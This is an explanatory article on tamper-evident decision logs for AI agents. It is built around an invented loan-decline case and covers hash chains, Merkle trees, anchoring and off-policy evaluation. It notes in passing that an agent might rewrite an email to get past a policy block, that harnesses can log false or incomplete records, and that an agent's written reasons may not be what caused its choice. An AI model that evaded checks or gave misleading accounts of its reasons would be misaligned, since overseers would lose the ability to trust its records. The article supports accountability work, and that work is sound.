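# Auditable decision logs for AI systems: what records of a model's choices can and cannot show about its reasons

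## What an AI decision log is and what it might prove

A decision log for an AI system is a time-ordered record of its inputs, the options it had, the choices it made, the actions that followed and any approvals people gave. Organisations keep these logs because AI systems now send emails, query databases, issue payments and sort applications. When somebody disputes an outcome weeks later, the log may be the only account of what the system did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical dispute. An office agent reads customer records, then drafts and sends an email for an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone then has to work out what happened, whether it broke a rule, and who or what was responsible.

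Proposals differ on how much a log should hold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to capture inputs, tool use, outputs and "reasoning traces", including the plans an agent rejected. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a paper on software design patterns for agents, says the record should cover both what the agent did and why it decided to act. Recording actions is mostly an engineering problem, but recording the reasons for them is harder, partly because of how these systems produce decisions.

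### From prompt to action

Most of these systems run on a large language model. The model receives a prompt, which contains instructions and whatever material the task needs, and produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, according to a University of New Mexico primer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. At low temperatures the software nearly always draws the most likely token, and higher temperatures give less likely tokens more of a chance. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers on different runs, and a logged choice is one of several the model might have produced.

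Many recent models write out some working before they answer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls by its usual name, chain of thought. People want it in the log because it reads like a record of the model's reasons. But the model generates it token by token, just as it generates the answer, and experiments are needed to show whether it reports what drove the answer.

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a database, an email account or a payment system, through a surrounding program that researchers call the harness. The harness, not the model, runs the tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The harness then carries out the operation, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The harness usually writes the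 log too, and often nothing else does. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record.

### What "immutable" usually means

An append-only log accepts new entries but lets nobody change or remove old ones, so a mistake stays in the log and the correction goes in as a new entry. A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes but doesn't necessarily prevent them. It commonly uses a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the links that follow. Nian and colleagues rank append-only storage one step above no protection, hash chains above that, and digitally signed entries at the top, because an outsider can verify a signature without relying on the system that produced the log.

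Anyone with enough access to the machines that store a decision log can overwrite it, though a good design makes the change detectable. Vendors and researchers often call such logs "immutable", which overstates the protection. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists "immutability" among the properties of a sound record but explains it as entries being "tamper evident or read only". The term is imprecise even for blockchains, which the draft of *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, introduced as "immutable digital ledger systems". Anyone with most of the block-producing power in a public blockchain can replace its recent blocks, and the owner of a private one can replace as many as they like.

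The payload is the full content of a logged event, as distinct from its hash and identifying fields. Many designs keep the payload in separate storage with tighter access and put only the hash and a few fields in the log. A checker can use the hash to confirm that a document produced later is the original, but can't recover the document from it. If the payload is lost, the log still passes verification even though the evidence is gone.

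### An invented case: application A-17

Suppose that a lender uses an AI agent to handle applications for personal loans. The lender, the applicant and every figure here are invented. The agent may approve an application, decline it or refer it to a loan officer, and it declines application A-17. The log then contains this entry:

| Field | Entry for A-17 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:32:07 UTC |
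| Model version | loan-agent 4.1, temperature 0.7 |
| Input | €12,000 over 48 months; monthly income €2,500; monthly debt payments €1,050; seven months in current job; home postcode; hash of three bank statements, with the statements themselves in separate storage |
| Options | approve; decline; refer to a loan officer |
| Choice | decline |
| Written reason | "Debt payments take up 42% of income, above the 40% threshold." |
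| Policy check | Lending rule 7, version 3: pass (above 40%, the agent may decline or refer) |
| Human approval | "Confirmed", account of loan officer 08, 10:32:16 UTC |

This entry is fairly detailed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists more fields, including the instruction behind a call, the inputs and outputs of each tool, the rule that matched and the approval status, but none for options the agent passed over. Other designs do record them. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a supervising component decides on proposals from other agents and logs each refusal with the rule the proposal would have broken. The written reason for A-17 is a weaker kind of record, since a language model composed it.

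### Five claims the entry could support

The lender might show this entry to the applicant, an auditor or a court, and might mean any of five things by it:

1. Nobody has altered the entry since the harness wrote it.
2. Nothing relevant is missing from the log.
3. The contents of the entry are true.
4. The decision followed the approved procedure.
5. The written reason is what produced the decision.

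People tend to slide from one of these to the next, and the evidence for one can be worthless for another.

Cryptography can detect changes made to a log entry after it is written. If a manager changes 42% to 48% after the applicant complains, the entry no longer matches its stored hash, unless the manager can also rebuild the rest of the chain. This protection starts only when the harness writes the entry, so it can't detect an entry that was false from the start. Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a hash chain to the record kept by a coding harness named aider and making the harness write false entries. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

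A log cannot show by itself that it is complete. Suppose the invented agent first chose to refer A-17, the program crashed, and a second run declined it. A log that contains only the second run looks orderly and passes every integrity check. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove the general point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Two different histories can produce the same log: one in which every action complied with the rules, and one with an extra action that broke them and that the agent's side left out. A checker who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both, so no reliable checker can certify from the log alone that every action complied. The remedy is a record that the agent's side does not write. At the lender, this might come from the system that posts decision letters. If that system sent 212 refusals in a day and the log contains 211, one is missing. Such gaps can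 arise unintentionally. When Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, with one vendor's model, 19 of the 28 saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Across all the harnesses they tested, misleading records were a minority, 33 of 365, but a reader with a single record could not tell which kind it was.

Whether an entry is true depends partly on facts outside the system. The log may establish that the agent received the figure of €1,050, but the applicant's bank would have to confirm that the applicant owes that much each month. If the figure includes a loan that the applicant paid off in August, the entry reproduces the input accurately but is still wrong about the applicant.

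To check whether a decision followed the approved procedure, an auditor needs the rule as it stood that day and every field the rule mentions. Nian and colleagues allow three results: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the record is not enough to decide. If the log's design omits one field, a whole class of rules can become uncheckable, however many events the log holds. The log can also lack context. In a variation on their email example, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log held only the final email, an auditor couldn't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a way around the block.

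Human approval is the step where a log most easily misleads. Zhao and colleagues give a teaching example in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The firm's policy requires prior permission from a separate authorization server, naming the recipient and the attachment. The mail system logged the delivery, but the server holds no such permission, so the email broke the policy despite the click. The "Confirmed" for A-17 is much like that click. It came nine seconds after the decline, and it establishes that someone using officer 08's account pressed a button. According to Zhao and colleagues, even a complete set of records cannot show what the approver understood or intended. Some designs require more than a click. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) requires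 a named approval with a recorded justification for actions that affect customers or are hard to reverse. A written justification would give a reviewer more to test than one word, but it would still be a stated reason, given by a person instead of a model.

Even if the log is complete and an entry is unaltered, true and compliant with every rule, the written reason about debt payments may have had nothing to do with the decline.

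### Cause, stated reason and justification

The word "reason" can refer to three different things in A-17. A cause of the decline is something in the input, the model or the sampling that, had it been different, would have led the agent to choose differently or made it less likely to decline. The stated reason is the sentence in the log. A justification is a consideration that supports declining under the lender's rules, whether or not the model responded to it.

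Suppose the agent in this invented case nearly always refers the same application to a loan officer when the postcode is different. Then the postcode is a cause of the decline. The debt share is the stated reason, and Rule 7 provides a justification because it permits the agent to decline at 42%. These don't contradict each other, and nobody has falsified anything. The log's input row includes the postcode, but nothing marks it as a cause of the decline.

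Conversely, the debt share may have influenced the model but still not justify the decline, because the figure included the loan that the applicant had already paid off. Or the debt share may be one of several causes, including random sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, a second run on identical input might have ended in a referral.

Whether the justification or the cause matters depends on who is asking. A lender that only has to show that its rules allowed the decline needs a justification, and the log entry provides much of it. An applicant who suspects that the lender treats some neighbourhoods worse than others wants to know the cause, and the written reason is nearly useless for that until someone has tested it. Philosophers have argued over the same problem in people, who also give respectable reasons that did not move them. Donald Davidson held in 1963 that a person's reasons explain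 an action only if they caused it. By that standard, the sentence in the log explains the decline of A-17 only if the debt share affected the decision.

### Recording the whole life of a model

Ojewale and colleagues offer the fullest general design for such records, and it covers more than single decisions. They define an audit trail for a language model as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the human decisions around them. The trail begins with the training data, or with the choice of a base model if the organisation buys one in, and continues through adaptation, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and incident handling.

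Unlike ordinary engineering logs, the design records human decisions as separate events. An approval might authorise a dataset or the release of a version to customers. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control, within limits of time or scope. An attestation records that someone vouches for a fact, such as that an evaluation was complete. Each of these entries names the person who owns the decision and includes the rationale, the models or deployments covered and any conditions. Software components called emitters send technical events to the same append-only store, where all events share these fields: an identifier, a time, the system and actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a "details" payload, and the hashes that link the event to its neighbours. Auditors can verify the chain and filter it by model or date. Ojewale and colleagues also wrote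 a small Python library that implements the design with a hash-chained text file, as evidence that the approach is feasible.

For A-17, such a trail would show who approved the version listed as "loan-agent 4.1", which evaluation they relied on, which kinds of loan they approved it for, and whether anyone had waived a test to get it released. A complaint about one decision often turns out to be about one of these earlier decisions, which a log that starts when the application arrives would not include.

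There is still little evidence that audit trails help in practice. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate theirs with scenarios and leave how auditors and regulators would use one to future research. In one scenario, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. Investigators can use the trail to establish which version was running, with which settings and whose approval, but they still have to analyse logs and interview staff to find out why this customer got that advice. Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". A verified sequence of events does not establish that one event caused the next, and Ojewale and colleagues leave questions of cause and responsibility to interpretation and organisational judgment.

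## What tamper-evident storage guarantees

Suppose the manager has the password to the machine that stores the log and changes 42% to 48% in the invented entry for A-17. Whether a later checker notices depends on what they can compare the log with.

### A hash of one entry

A hash function computes a short, fixed-length value from data of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing a single character produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash, and all the methods below depend on that.

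Before hashing the A-17 entry, the harness has to convert its fields into a sequence of bytes that every checker can reproduce. If one program wrote the income as 2500 and another as 2500.0, or if they listed the fields in different orders, an unaltered entry would fail the check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype logger for AI agents whose binary format prevents this by fixing the order of the fields and the encoding of numbers.

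A hash stored next to the entry protects it against little more than accidental changes, because the manager can hash the new text and overwrite the old hash too.

### Chaining the entries

With rᵢ for entry number i, hᵢ for its hash and H for the hash function, the formula for a hash chain is

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose A-17 is the 17th entry in a log that holds 1,024 entries by Friday. Then h₁₇ depends on the text of A-17 and on h₁₆, h₁₈ depends on h₁₇, and so on up to h₁₀₂₄, which depends on every entry. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) uses essentially this formula to record whether an agent had authority for each of its tool calls.

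How much the chain helps depends on how thorough the manager is:

| What the manager changes | What a checker finds |
|---|---|
| The text of A-17 | The text no longer matches h₁₇ |
| The text and h₁₇ | Entry 18 no longer matches h₁₈, which came from the old h₁₇ |
| The text and every hash from h₁₇ to h₁₀₂₄ | Nothing; the whole chain is consistent |
| The same, but an auditor has kept a copy of the original h₁₀₂₄ | The new h₁₀₂₄ differs from the auditor's copy |

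Anyone who can write to the file can defeat a bare hash chain by recomputing every hash after the altered entry, because the formula contains no secret. The manager would have to redo 1,008 hashes, which would take about a twentieth of a second at the speed at which Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype records events. A vendor's statement that its log is hash-chained therefore gives little assurance unless one also knows who else holds a copy of a hash.

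The auditor only has to keep Friday's 32-byte hash. With it, the auditor can tell if the 1,024 entries presented differ from those that existed on Friday, but not which entry changed or what it originally contained. An old copy of the log would show both, and copies of earlier hashes would help narrow down which entry changed. Friday's hash also can't reveal changes to entries written after Friday.

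### Logs on a machine that an attacker may take over

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, written by Schneier and Kelsey in the late 1990s, considers a machine that keeps its own log and that an attacker may later take over. Examples include an electronic wallet and a computer whose user might want to "rewrite history". The machine is only occasionally in contact with a second, trusted machine, and the aim is to protect the entries written before the takeover.

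Their method adds a secret key to the chain, and both machines start with a copy. The logging machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for an entry, then hashes the key, keeps the result as the key for the next entry and erases the old one. Because nobody can run a hash backwards, an attacker who takes over after entry 17 finds the key for entry 18 but can't recover the one for entry 17, and so can't give a rewritten A-17 a valid code. The trusted machine still has the starting key, from which it can compute all the others and check every code. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee were the first to define this property, called forward integrity, which means that an attacker can't alter entries logged before the break-in without being detected.

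Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an attacker who takes over the logging machine can write anything to the log from then on, and that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing deletion requires write-once disks or a paper printout. The cryptography only ensures that the trusted machine notices the loss at the next contact. If the two machines always had a fast and reliable connection, the scheme would be unnecessary, because each entry could be sent to the trusted machine as it was written.

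The method suits a bank protecting its wallets against thieves better than it suits the dispute over A-17, where the applicant distrusts the lender. The lender would presumably own both machines, and whoever has the starting key can compute every later key and rewrite any entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead assumes that the party writing the log is untrustworthy from the first entry.

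### From a chain to a tree

An untrusted log owner has to prove its claims to outsiders, and with a hash chain these proofs can require a lot of data. To show the applicant that A-17 belongs to the log whose last hash the auditor holds, the lender would have to hand over data for each of the 1,007 later entries.

A Merkle tree lets the applicant check an entry with far less data. The lender hashes each of the 1,024 entries, hashes the results in pairs to get 512, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains after ten rounds. To check A-17 against the root, the applicant hashes the entry and combines the result with the hash of entry 18, then combines each new result in turn with the hashes covering entries 19–20, 21–24, 25–32, 1–16, 33–64, 65–128, 129–256, 257–512 and 513–1,024. The lender supplies these ten hashes, which total 320 bytes. If the final result equals the root,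 A-17 was in the log exactly as shown. The applicant receives only hashes of other people's entries.

The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a recorder for agents on personal computers, and reports measured proofs of 10 hashes for 1,000 entries and 14 for 10,000. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3 KB proof, where a hash chain might need 800 MB.

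Besides this membership proof, Crosby and Wallach define an incremental proof, which shows that a newer root covers the same early entries as an older one. Suppose the auditor has Monday's root, over the first 512 entries, and Friday's root, over all 1,024. The lender supplies one hash, which covers entries 513 to 1,024. If combining it with Monday's root gives Friday's root, the first 512 entries are the same in both versions of the log. Log sizes that don't divide this evenly require a few more hashes.

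Neither proof helps unless someone asks for it. The lender could keep two logs, one with 42% in the entry for A-17 and one with 48%, and show them to different people. Researchers call this a fork, or equivocation. Both logs would be valid trees, so only someone who compared their roots would discover the difference. Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who submits an entry to immediately send auditors the signed root they receive, and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

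Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of this type, keeps public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. According to Zhang, it covers billions of certificates and relies on outsiders exchanging roots to detect forks. Loan decisions lack such a group of outsiders, because hardly anyone except the applicant, an auditor and perhaps a regulator would have a reason or permission to look at the lender's roots.

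### Signatures and anchoring

In a dispute, the holder of a root has to show where it came from, so the lender signs it. The lender makes the signature with a private key that only it should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the lender signs two different roots for the same 1,024 entries, anyone who obtains both can prove the fork. But the lender can also sign a false history. The public key has to come from somewhere other than the log, since a forger could supply a matching key with the forged signature.

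Anchoring records the root at a known time in a place where the lender can't alter it. The lender might send it to an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. Racioppi chose timestamping services. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a blockchain, which stores only the 32-byte root and a pointer to the previous one, but they don't recommend that for everybody. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for an internal audit. If both sides have agreed in advance on whom to trust, a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler. A public blockchain makes sense when they have no such agreement.

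The owner can still rewrite entries logged since the last anchor without being noticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost of keeping this window short. If an agent logs one event per second and the recorder anchors every 100 events, the window is 100 seconds. Anchoring 100,000 events then costs about $2.30 on a low-fee network that runs on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Anchoring every ten events cuts the window to ten seconds and costs ten times as much. The team measured the computing effort on a test network and assumed the fees, so the dollar amounts are projections.

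When a log fills slowly, there is more time to alter an entry before it is anchored. If the lender records 400 decisions a day, a batch of 100 takes six hours to fill, which gives the manager plenty of time to edit A-17 after the applicant calls to complain. Such a lender would do better to anchor at fixed intervals, such as every ten minutes, however few entries have come in.

### The Agent Flight Recorder tests

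The prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues published in September 2026 combines all of these layers. For every action, it records what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved the action, what was executed and what changed as a result. It also records the sources the agent had used, the software versions and any other agent that had requested the action. It leaves out the model's written reasoning. The recorder groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree, hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's hash, and anchors the result.

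To test which layer detects what, the team generated a synthetic log that imitates an agent making 10,000 tool calls. They tampered with it at ten positions, eight spread through the interior plus the last two entries, and ran the verifier each time. The percentages are shares of those ten positions:

| Attack | Log without hashes | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
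| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The chain failed to detect edits only to the last entry in the log, because no later entry contained its hash, so the 90% does not mean that one edit in ten generally goes unnoticed. In a log of 10,000 entries, only one is unprotected, but it may well be the one somebody wants to change right after an incident. The tree protects that entry too, because the recorder stores a hash of every entry when it seals the batch.

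The fork results matter more when the log's owner is the suspect. In the edit tests, the attacker changed an entry and left the later hashes alone. An attacker who also recomputes those hashes creates a second consistent history, called a fork. Neither the chain nor the tree detected a fork at any position unless the verifier had an anchored root for comparison, which raised detection from 0% to 100%.

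These rates are expected from how hashes work, and each tamper test was run only once, so the results mostly confirm that the software works as designed. The time and storage measurements are more informative. With every layer switched on, recording took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The abstract presents these figures as added overhead, but the detailed results give them as totals, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the recorder had to build and sign the anchor. On five real recordings of a coding agent, with only 38 events in total, the overhead was about 14 microseconds per event. A single call to a language model takes far longer than any of these recording times.

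The team also planted failures in the synthetic logs and searched for them. A text search of the plain log for one policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A query on the structured fields returned only the correct one. Any improvement came from the choice of fields, not the cryptography. The team chose both the failures and the queries, and compared its recorder with a plain log rather than a mature audit product, so the size of the gap may differ in other systems.

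### What the attack model leaves out

The tests assume an attacker who takes over the machine and tries to edit, delete or reorder existing entries, or to fork the log. They also assume that at least one safeguard survives outside the attacker's control, whether the anchored roots, the verifiers' keys and monitoring, or a copy of the log on another machine. Like Schneier and Kelsey, Bindschaedler and colleagues make no guarantees about entries written after the takeover.

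They also state that completeness is not a goal. A checker can notice that a whole batch is missing, because the next batch's hash depends on it, but cannot detect an action that bypassed the recorder. An operator can also delay anchoring, so somebody outside has to watch for that. As a partial remedy, they propose, but have not built, a recorder that runs on hardware that can attest which software is running, so that an outsider could check that the operator had not disabled the recorder.

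Two of the other designs come with stronger claims. Racioppi places a proxy between the agent and its tools and has the tools accept connections only from the proxy, so that every call must pass through the logger. The arrangement is sensible, but the system is still under construction, and nobody has measured whether it meets its target of 100% coverage. In the loan case, the lender would also run the proxy and could presumably give an agent another way to reach the tools.

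Zhang sketches a proof of completeness for PunkGo, but it covers only actions that pass the recorder's own permission and budget checks. In one test with 20 actions, PunkGo logged the 15 permitted ones and, by design, none of the five forbidden attempts, so an investigator could not learn from the log what the agent had tried and failed to do. When an agent runs a program, PunkGo records the input and output hashes that the agent submits without checking that they correspond to anything real. The design also does not defend against a user with full control of the machine, who could stop the recorder and rebuild the tree.

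### The gap between deciding and storing

An honest lender can also lose entries. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before writing it to disk, and a power failure in between destroys it. If an agent acts first and logs in the background, the action briefly has no lasting record. Suppose the agent declines A-17, the letter goes out, and the server crashes before the entry reaches the disk. The chain still passes verification after the restart because the stored chain never included an entry for A-17.

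Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, a paper from August, argues that no clever design removes this gap: a system either waits for the disk or risks losing the record. His prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, makes the choice explicit. For each policy decision it returns a signed receipt, which states whether the record was on the disk at that point. He measured the cost on one Apple computer with four parallel workers:

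| Setting | Median delay per decision | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check without any record | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million |
| Signed receipt, record possibly still in memory | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed receipt, record on disk | 16.0 milliseconds | about 242 |

Waiting for the disk makes each decision about 113 times slower. For a lender with a few hundred applications a day, a 16-millisecond delay is negligible, so it should wait. A company that screens thousands of card payments per second on one such machine would have to decide whether to wait. Adding workers wouldn't help, because the prototype keeps all records in a single order and the workers have to queue. With eight workers, the median delay rose to 32 milliseconds.

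The receipts also make some omissions provable. If the applicant received one with the decline and the lender later drops A-17 from the log, the applicant still has signed evidence that the entry existed. When a request is repeated with the same identifier, the prototype returns the original decision if the content is the same and refuses the request if the content has changed. A second run on A-17 after a crash therefore couldn't replace the first, as long as the first record had reached the disk and the lender's system reused the identifier.

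Beshane notes that an operator can still leave out records that it hasn't yet sealed into a signed batch, sign two different histories, or restore an older valid copy of the entire log. The model's name, the user's identity and the time are whatever the calling program supplied. The guarantee that a record is on disk also depends on the operating system and the drive correctly reporting that they have stored it. One researcher made the measurements, using one simple text-matching rule as the policy. This line of work calls for some caution because Beshane reports that the software released for an earlier RuntimeGuard paper did not reproduce the paper's performance figures. That software also included a dummy circuit for cryptographic proofs, which he has now removed.

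### Proving that a fixed rule was applied

The methods described so far protect the record of a decision. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, addresses the decision itself. It defines procedural regularity to mean that decisions follow a rule announced in advance and applied consistently in every case. A lender could prove this by publishing its software and its applicants' data, but that would hardly be acceptable. Kroll and colleagues show that the lender can keep most of this information secret and still prove that it followed the rule.

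A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. For example, on 1 September the lender combines the text of its lending rules with a long random key, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Nobody can recover the rules from the hash. If a court later asks for the rules, the lender reveals the text and the key, and anyone can check that they produce the published hash. The lender therefore can't substitute rules that it wrote after the complaint. The random key matters when the content is easy to guess. The choice recorded for A-17 had three possible values, so with a plain hash anyone could hash all three and see which one matched. If the lender refuses to reveal the text and the key, or loses the key, the court will know that something is wrong but not what the rules were.

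The other main tool, a zero-knowledge proof, lets a checker verify a statement about committed data without seeing the data. The lender commits to Rule 7, to the applicant's income and debt payments, and to the result of the policy check. It then proves that the committed rule, applied to the committed figures, gives the committed result. A regulator could verify this for every application in September and know that the same threshold applied to all of them, without learning the threshold or anybody's income. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk by Kroll, describes audit logs made this way, which let the public check that all decisions were made under the same policy.

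For A-17, a proof about Rule 7 would cover the division of €1,050 by €2,500 and the permission to decline, but not the model's choice to decline instead of referring. To prove that loan-agent 4.1 produced the decline, the lender would need a proof of the model's whole computation. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 does not provide one. Its signatures show that the holder of a key signed a statement, as Beshane points out, not that any model ran. The proof would also have to fix the random draw in advance. Otherwise the lender could run the agent five times, keep the one decline and give a valid proof that the model had produced it.

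Even a perfect proof of this sort would not show whether the reasons were good. A lender could commit to a rule that declines everyone from certain postcodes, follow it without exception and prove this to each applicant. If the lender commits to a model instead of a written rule, the proof shows that the same model handled every application. In the version of the invented case where the postcode causes the decline, that proof would succeed every time, because the model treated A-17 as it treats everyone from that postcode.

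*Accountable Algorithms* presents procedural regularity as a basis for investigating other questions, such as whether a system discriminates or complies with the law. With proof that one fixed rule decided every case, an investigator can test that rule and apply the findings to A-17. Without that proof, the lender could submit an acceptable rule for testing and use a different one on its customers.

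### Which of the five claims cryptography settles

Of the five claims that the lender might make about the entry for A-17, cryptography settles one and part of another.

| Claim | Does cryptography settle it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the entry since the harness wrote it | Yes, once an outsider holds a root that covers the entry, except for changes made before the outsider received it |
| Nothing relevant is missing from the log | No. A checker can detect the removal of anchored entries, and a signed receipt can expose an omission, but an event that never reached the recorder is undetectable from the log |
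| The contents of the entry are true | No. A false debt figure hashes as well as a correct one |
| The decision followed the approved procedure | In part. The lender can prove that it applied a fixed, written rule to the recorded figures, if the figures are right |
| The written reason is what produced the decision | No. The hash shows only that this is the sentence the harness stored |

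## What chosen and rejected options reveal

The written reason for declining A-17, the invented application, is that debt payments take up 42% of income. Above 40%, Rule 7 lets the agent either decline or refer. That reason would justify a referral equally well, so it can't explain why the agent declined. A reader can notice this only because the entry lists "refer to a loan officer" among the options. Rejected options help readers test the agent's stated reason, but how much they help depends on how they got into the log.

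### Four kinds of rejected option

The options field for A-17 is a fixed menu from the harness. It establishes that the harness would have accepted a referral, but not that the model came anywhere near making one. Developers who want more than the menu log four different things as "rejected options":

| What the log holds | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Less probable next tokens | The model gave each token a certain probability at that point in the text | Whether the token would have led to a different action |
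| Complete answers that ranked below the winner | The system produced them, and a scoring step preferred another | What the scoring step responded to |
| Alternatives that the model lists in its text | The model wrote the list | Whether the alternatives were available, and whether the model weighed them |
| Proposed actions that a rule or a person stopped | The model requested the action and a check blocked it | Why the model requested it |

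Token probabilities show how close the agent came to another choice, if it answers at once. Suppose the agent must reply with a single word, and the log gives "decline" a probability of 0.78, "refer" 0.20 and "approve" 0.02, after the temperature adjustment. On identical input it would refer about one time in five. Researchers use the same method in experiments. *Social Priors* (2026) offers a model two tasks labelled A and B, reads the choice from the probabilities of the two letters as the first token, and repeats every pair in the opposite order. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out conditions for treating such probabilities as preferences. Tokens that stand for no option should get no probability, and relabelling an option should not change how often the model picks it.

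Most agents write out some working before they choose, so the probability recorded for the choice depends on that working. Once the working ends with "so I should decline", the word "decline" may have a probability of 0.99, even if the agent refers the same application in one fresh run out of five. Most of the less probable tokens within the working are just other wordings, such as "exceeds" for "is above".

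A complete answer that the system rejected is a more substantial alternative. If the system drafted both a referral and a decline for A-17 and scored them 0.61 and 0.64, it came close to choosing the referral. The investigator then has to find out what the score measures, since it might reflect how polite each letter is rather than whether the case should be referred.

A list of options in the model's own text is much weaker evidence. Suppose the agent writes that it considered approving the loan, offering a smaller one, and declining. It has no tool for offering a smaller loan, so that option was never available, and the list omits "refer", which was available. The model may also have listed alternatives because the prompt asked for them, after earlier text had already settled the choice. An experiment is needed to find out whether it weighed any of them.

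Blocked actions are the best evidence of what an agent would have done without intervention. The reason for a block is also easier to establish, because it comes from a rule or a person rather than the model. The recorder PunkGo discards this evidence; in its test, it kept no trace of the five forbidden attempts.

### What another policy would have achieved

An option's propensity is the probability, at the moment of choice, that the system would pick it. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) lists four items that a log needs for each decision if analysts are to learn from it: the situation, the action, the outcome and the action's propensity. With these, an analyst can estimate how a different policy, or way of choosing, would have performed on the same cases. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation.

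Suppose the invented lender wants to know how often things would end well if the agent referred everyone. A referral ends well if a later review upholds the loan officer's decision. In ten applications, the agent had a propensity of 0.2 to refer each one, and it referred two. The analyst gives a good outcome the value 1 and a bad one 0, divides the value for each referral by 0.2, counts zero for the other eight applications, and takes the mean over all ten:

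- If both referrals ended well, the estimate is (1/0.2 + 1/0.2) / 10 = 1.0.
- If only one did, it is (1/0.2 + 0/0.2) / 10 = 0.5.

The agent refers only one application in five, so dividing by 0.2 makes each referral count five times. This method, called the inverse-propensity estimate, is right on average because an application that would end well after a referral contributes 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) credits the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

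Ten applications are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the agent had referred three and all three had ended well, the estimate would be 1.5, which is impossible for a success rate. There is also an 11% chance that the agent would refer none of the ten, and the estimate would then be zero even if every referral would have succeeded. When the true success rate is 1.0, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.63 with ten applications and 0.06 with a thousand. As *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback* (2018) points out, the error can be large when the policy that produced the log differs a lot from the one being evaluated.

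An agent that always takes its top option leaves no data for estimating how the other options would have turned out. If it declines every application like A-17, the propensity of referring is zero and the log contains no referrals. The sum then has no terms, and the data are the same whether referrals would have gone well or badly. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) states that the logging policy has to give some probability to every option that the other policy would take. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) avoids this requirement for rankings, such as search results, by using the randomness in what users click. A loan applicant receives one decision, so there is no comparable randomness.

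The lender could instead guarantee every option a small minimum probability. Some applications would then be decided at random, which is hard to defend for approvals and declines. Random referrals seem more acceptable because they mainly take up a loan officer's time. The choice of probabilities also affects how accurate the estimates are. In an example from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), choosing all actions with equal probability often produced estimates near zero or one from small samples, and a better choice of probabilities reduced the error substantially.

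The entry for A-17 records a temperature but no propensity. Unless the agent answers in its first token, the lender would have to estimate the propensity by running the same application many times and counting the results.

Even exact propensities in a log only let a reader calculate what another policy would have achieved. The result is the same whether a propensity of 0.2 came from the debt share, the postcode or a random-number generator in the harness.

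### Two rules that fit the same decisions

An investigator might look for the reason in a pattern across many decisions. Here are four more invented decisions from the same lender, with the predictions of two possible rules. The income rule declines everyone who earns less than €3,000 a month, and the postcode rule declines everyone from the south of the city. The fifth applicant is still waiting for a decision.

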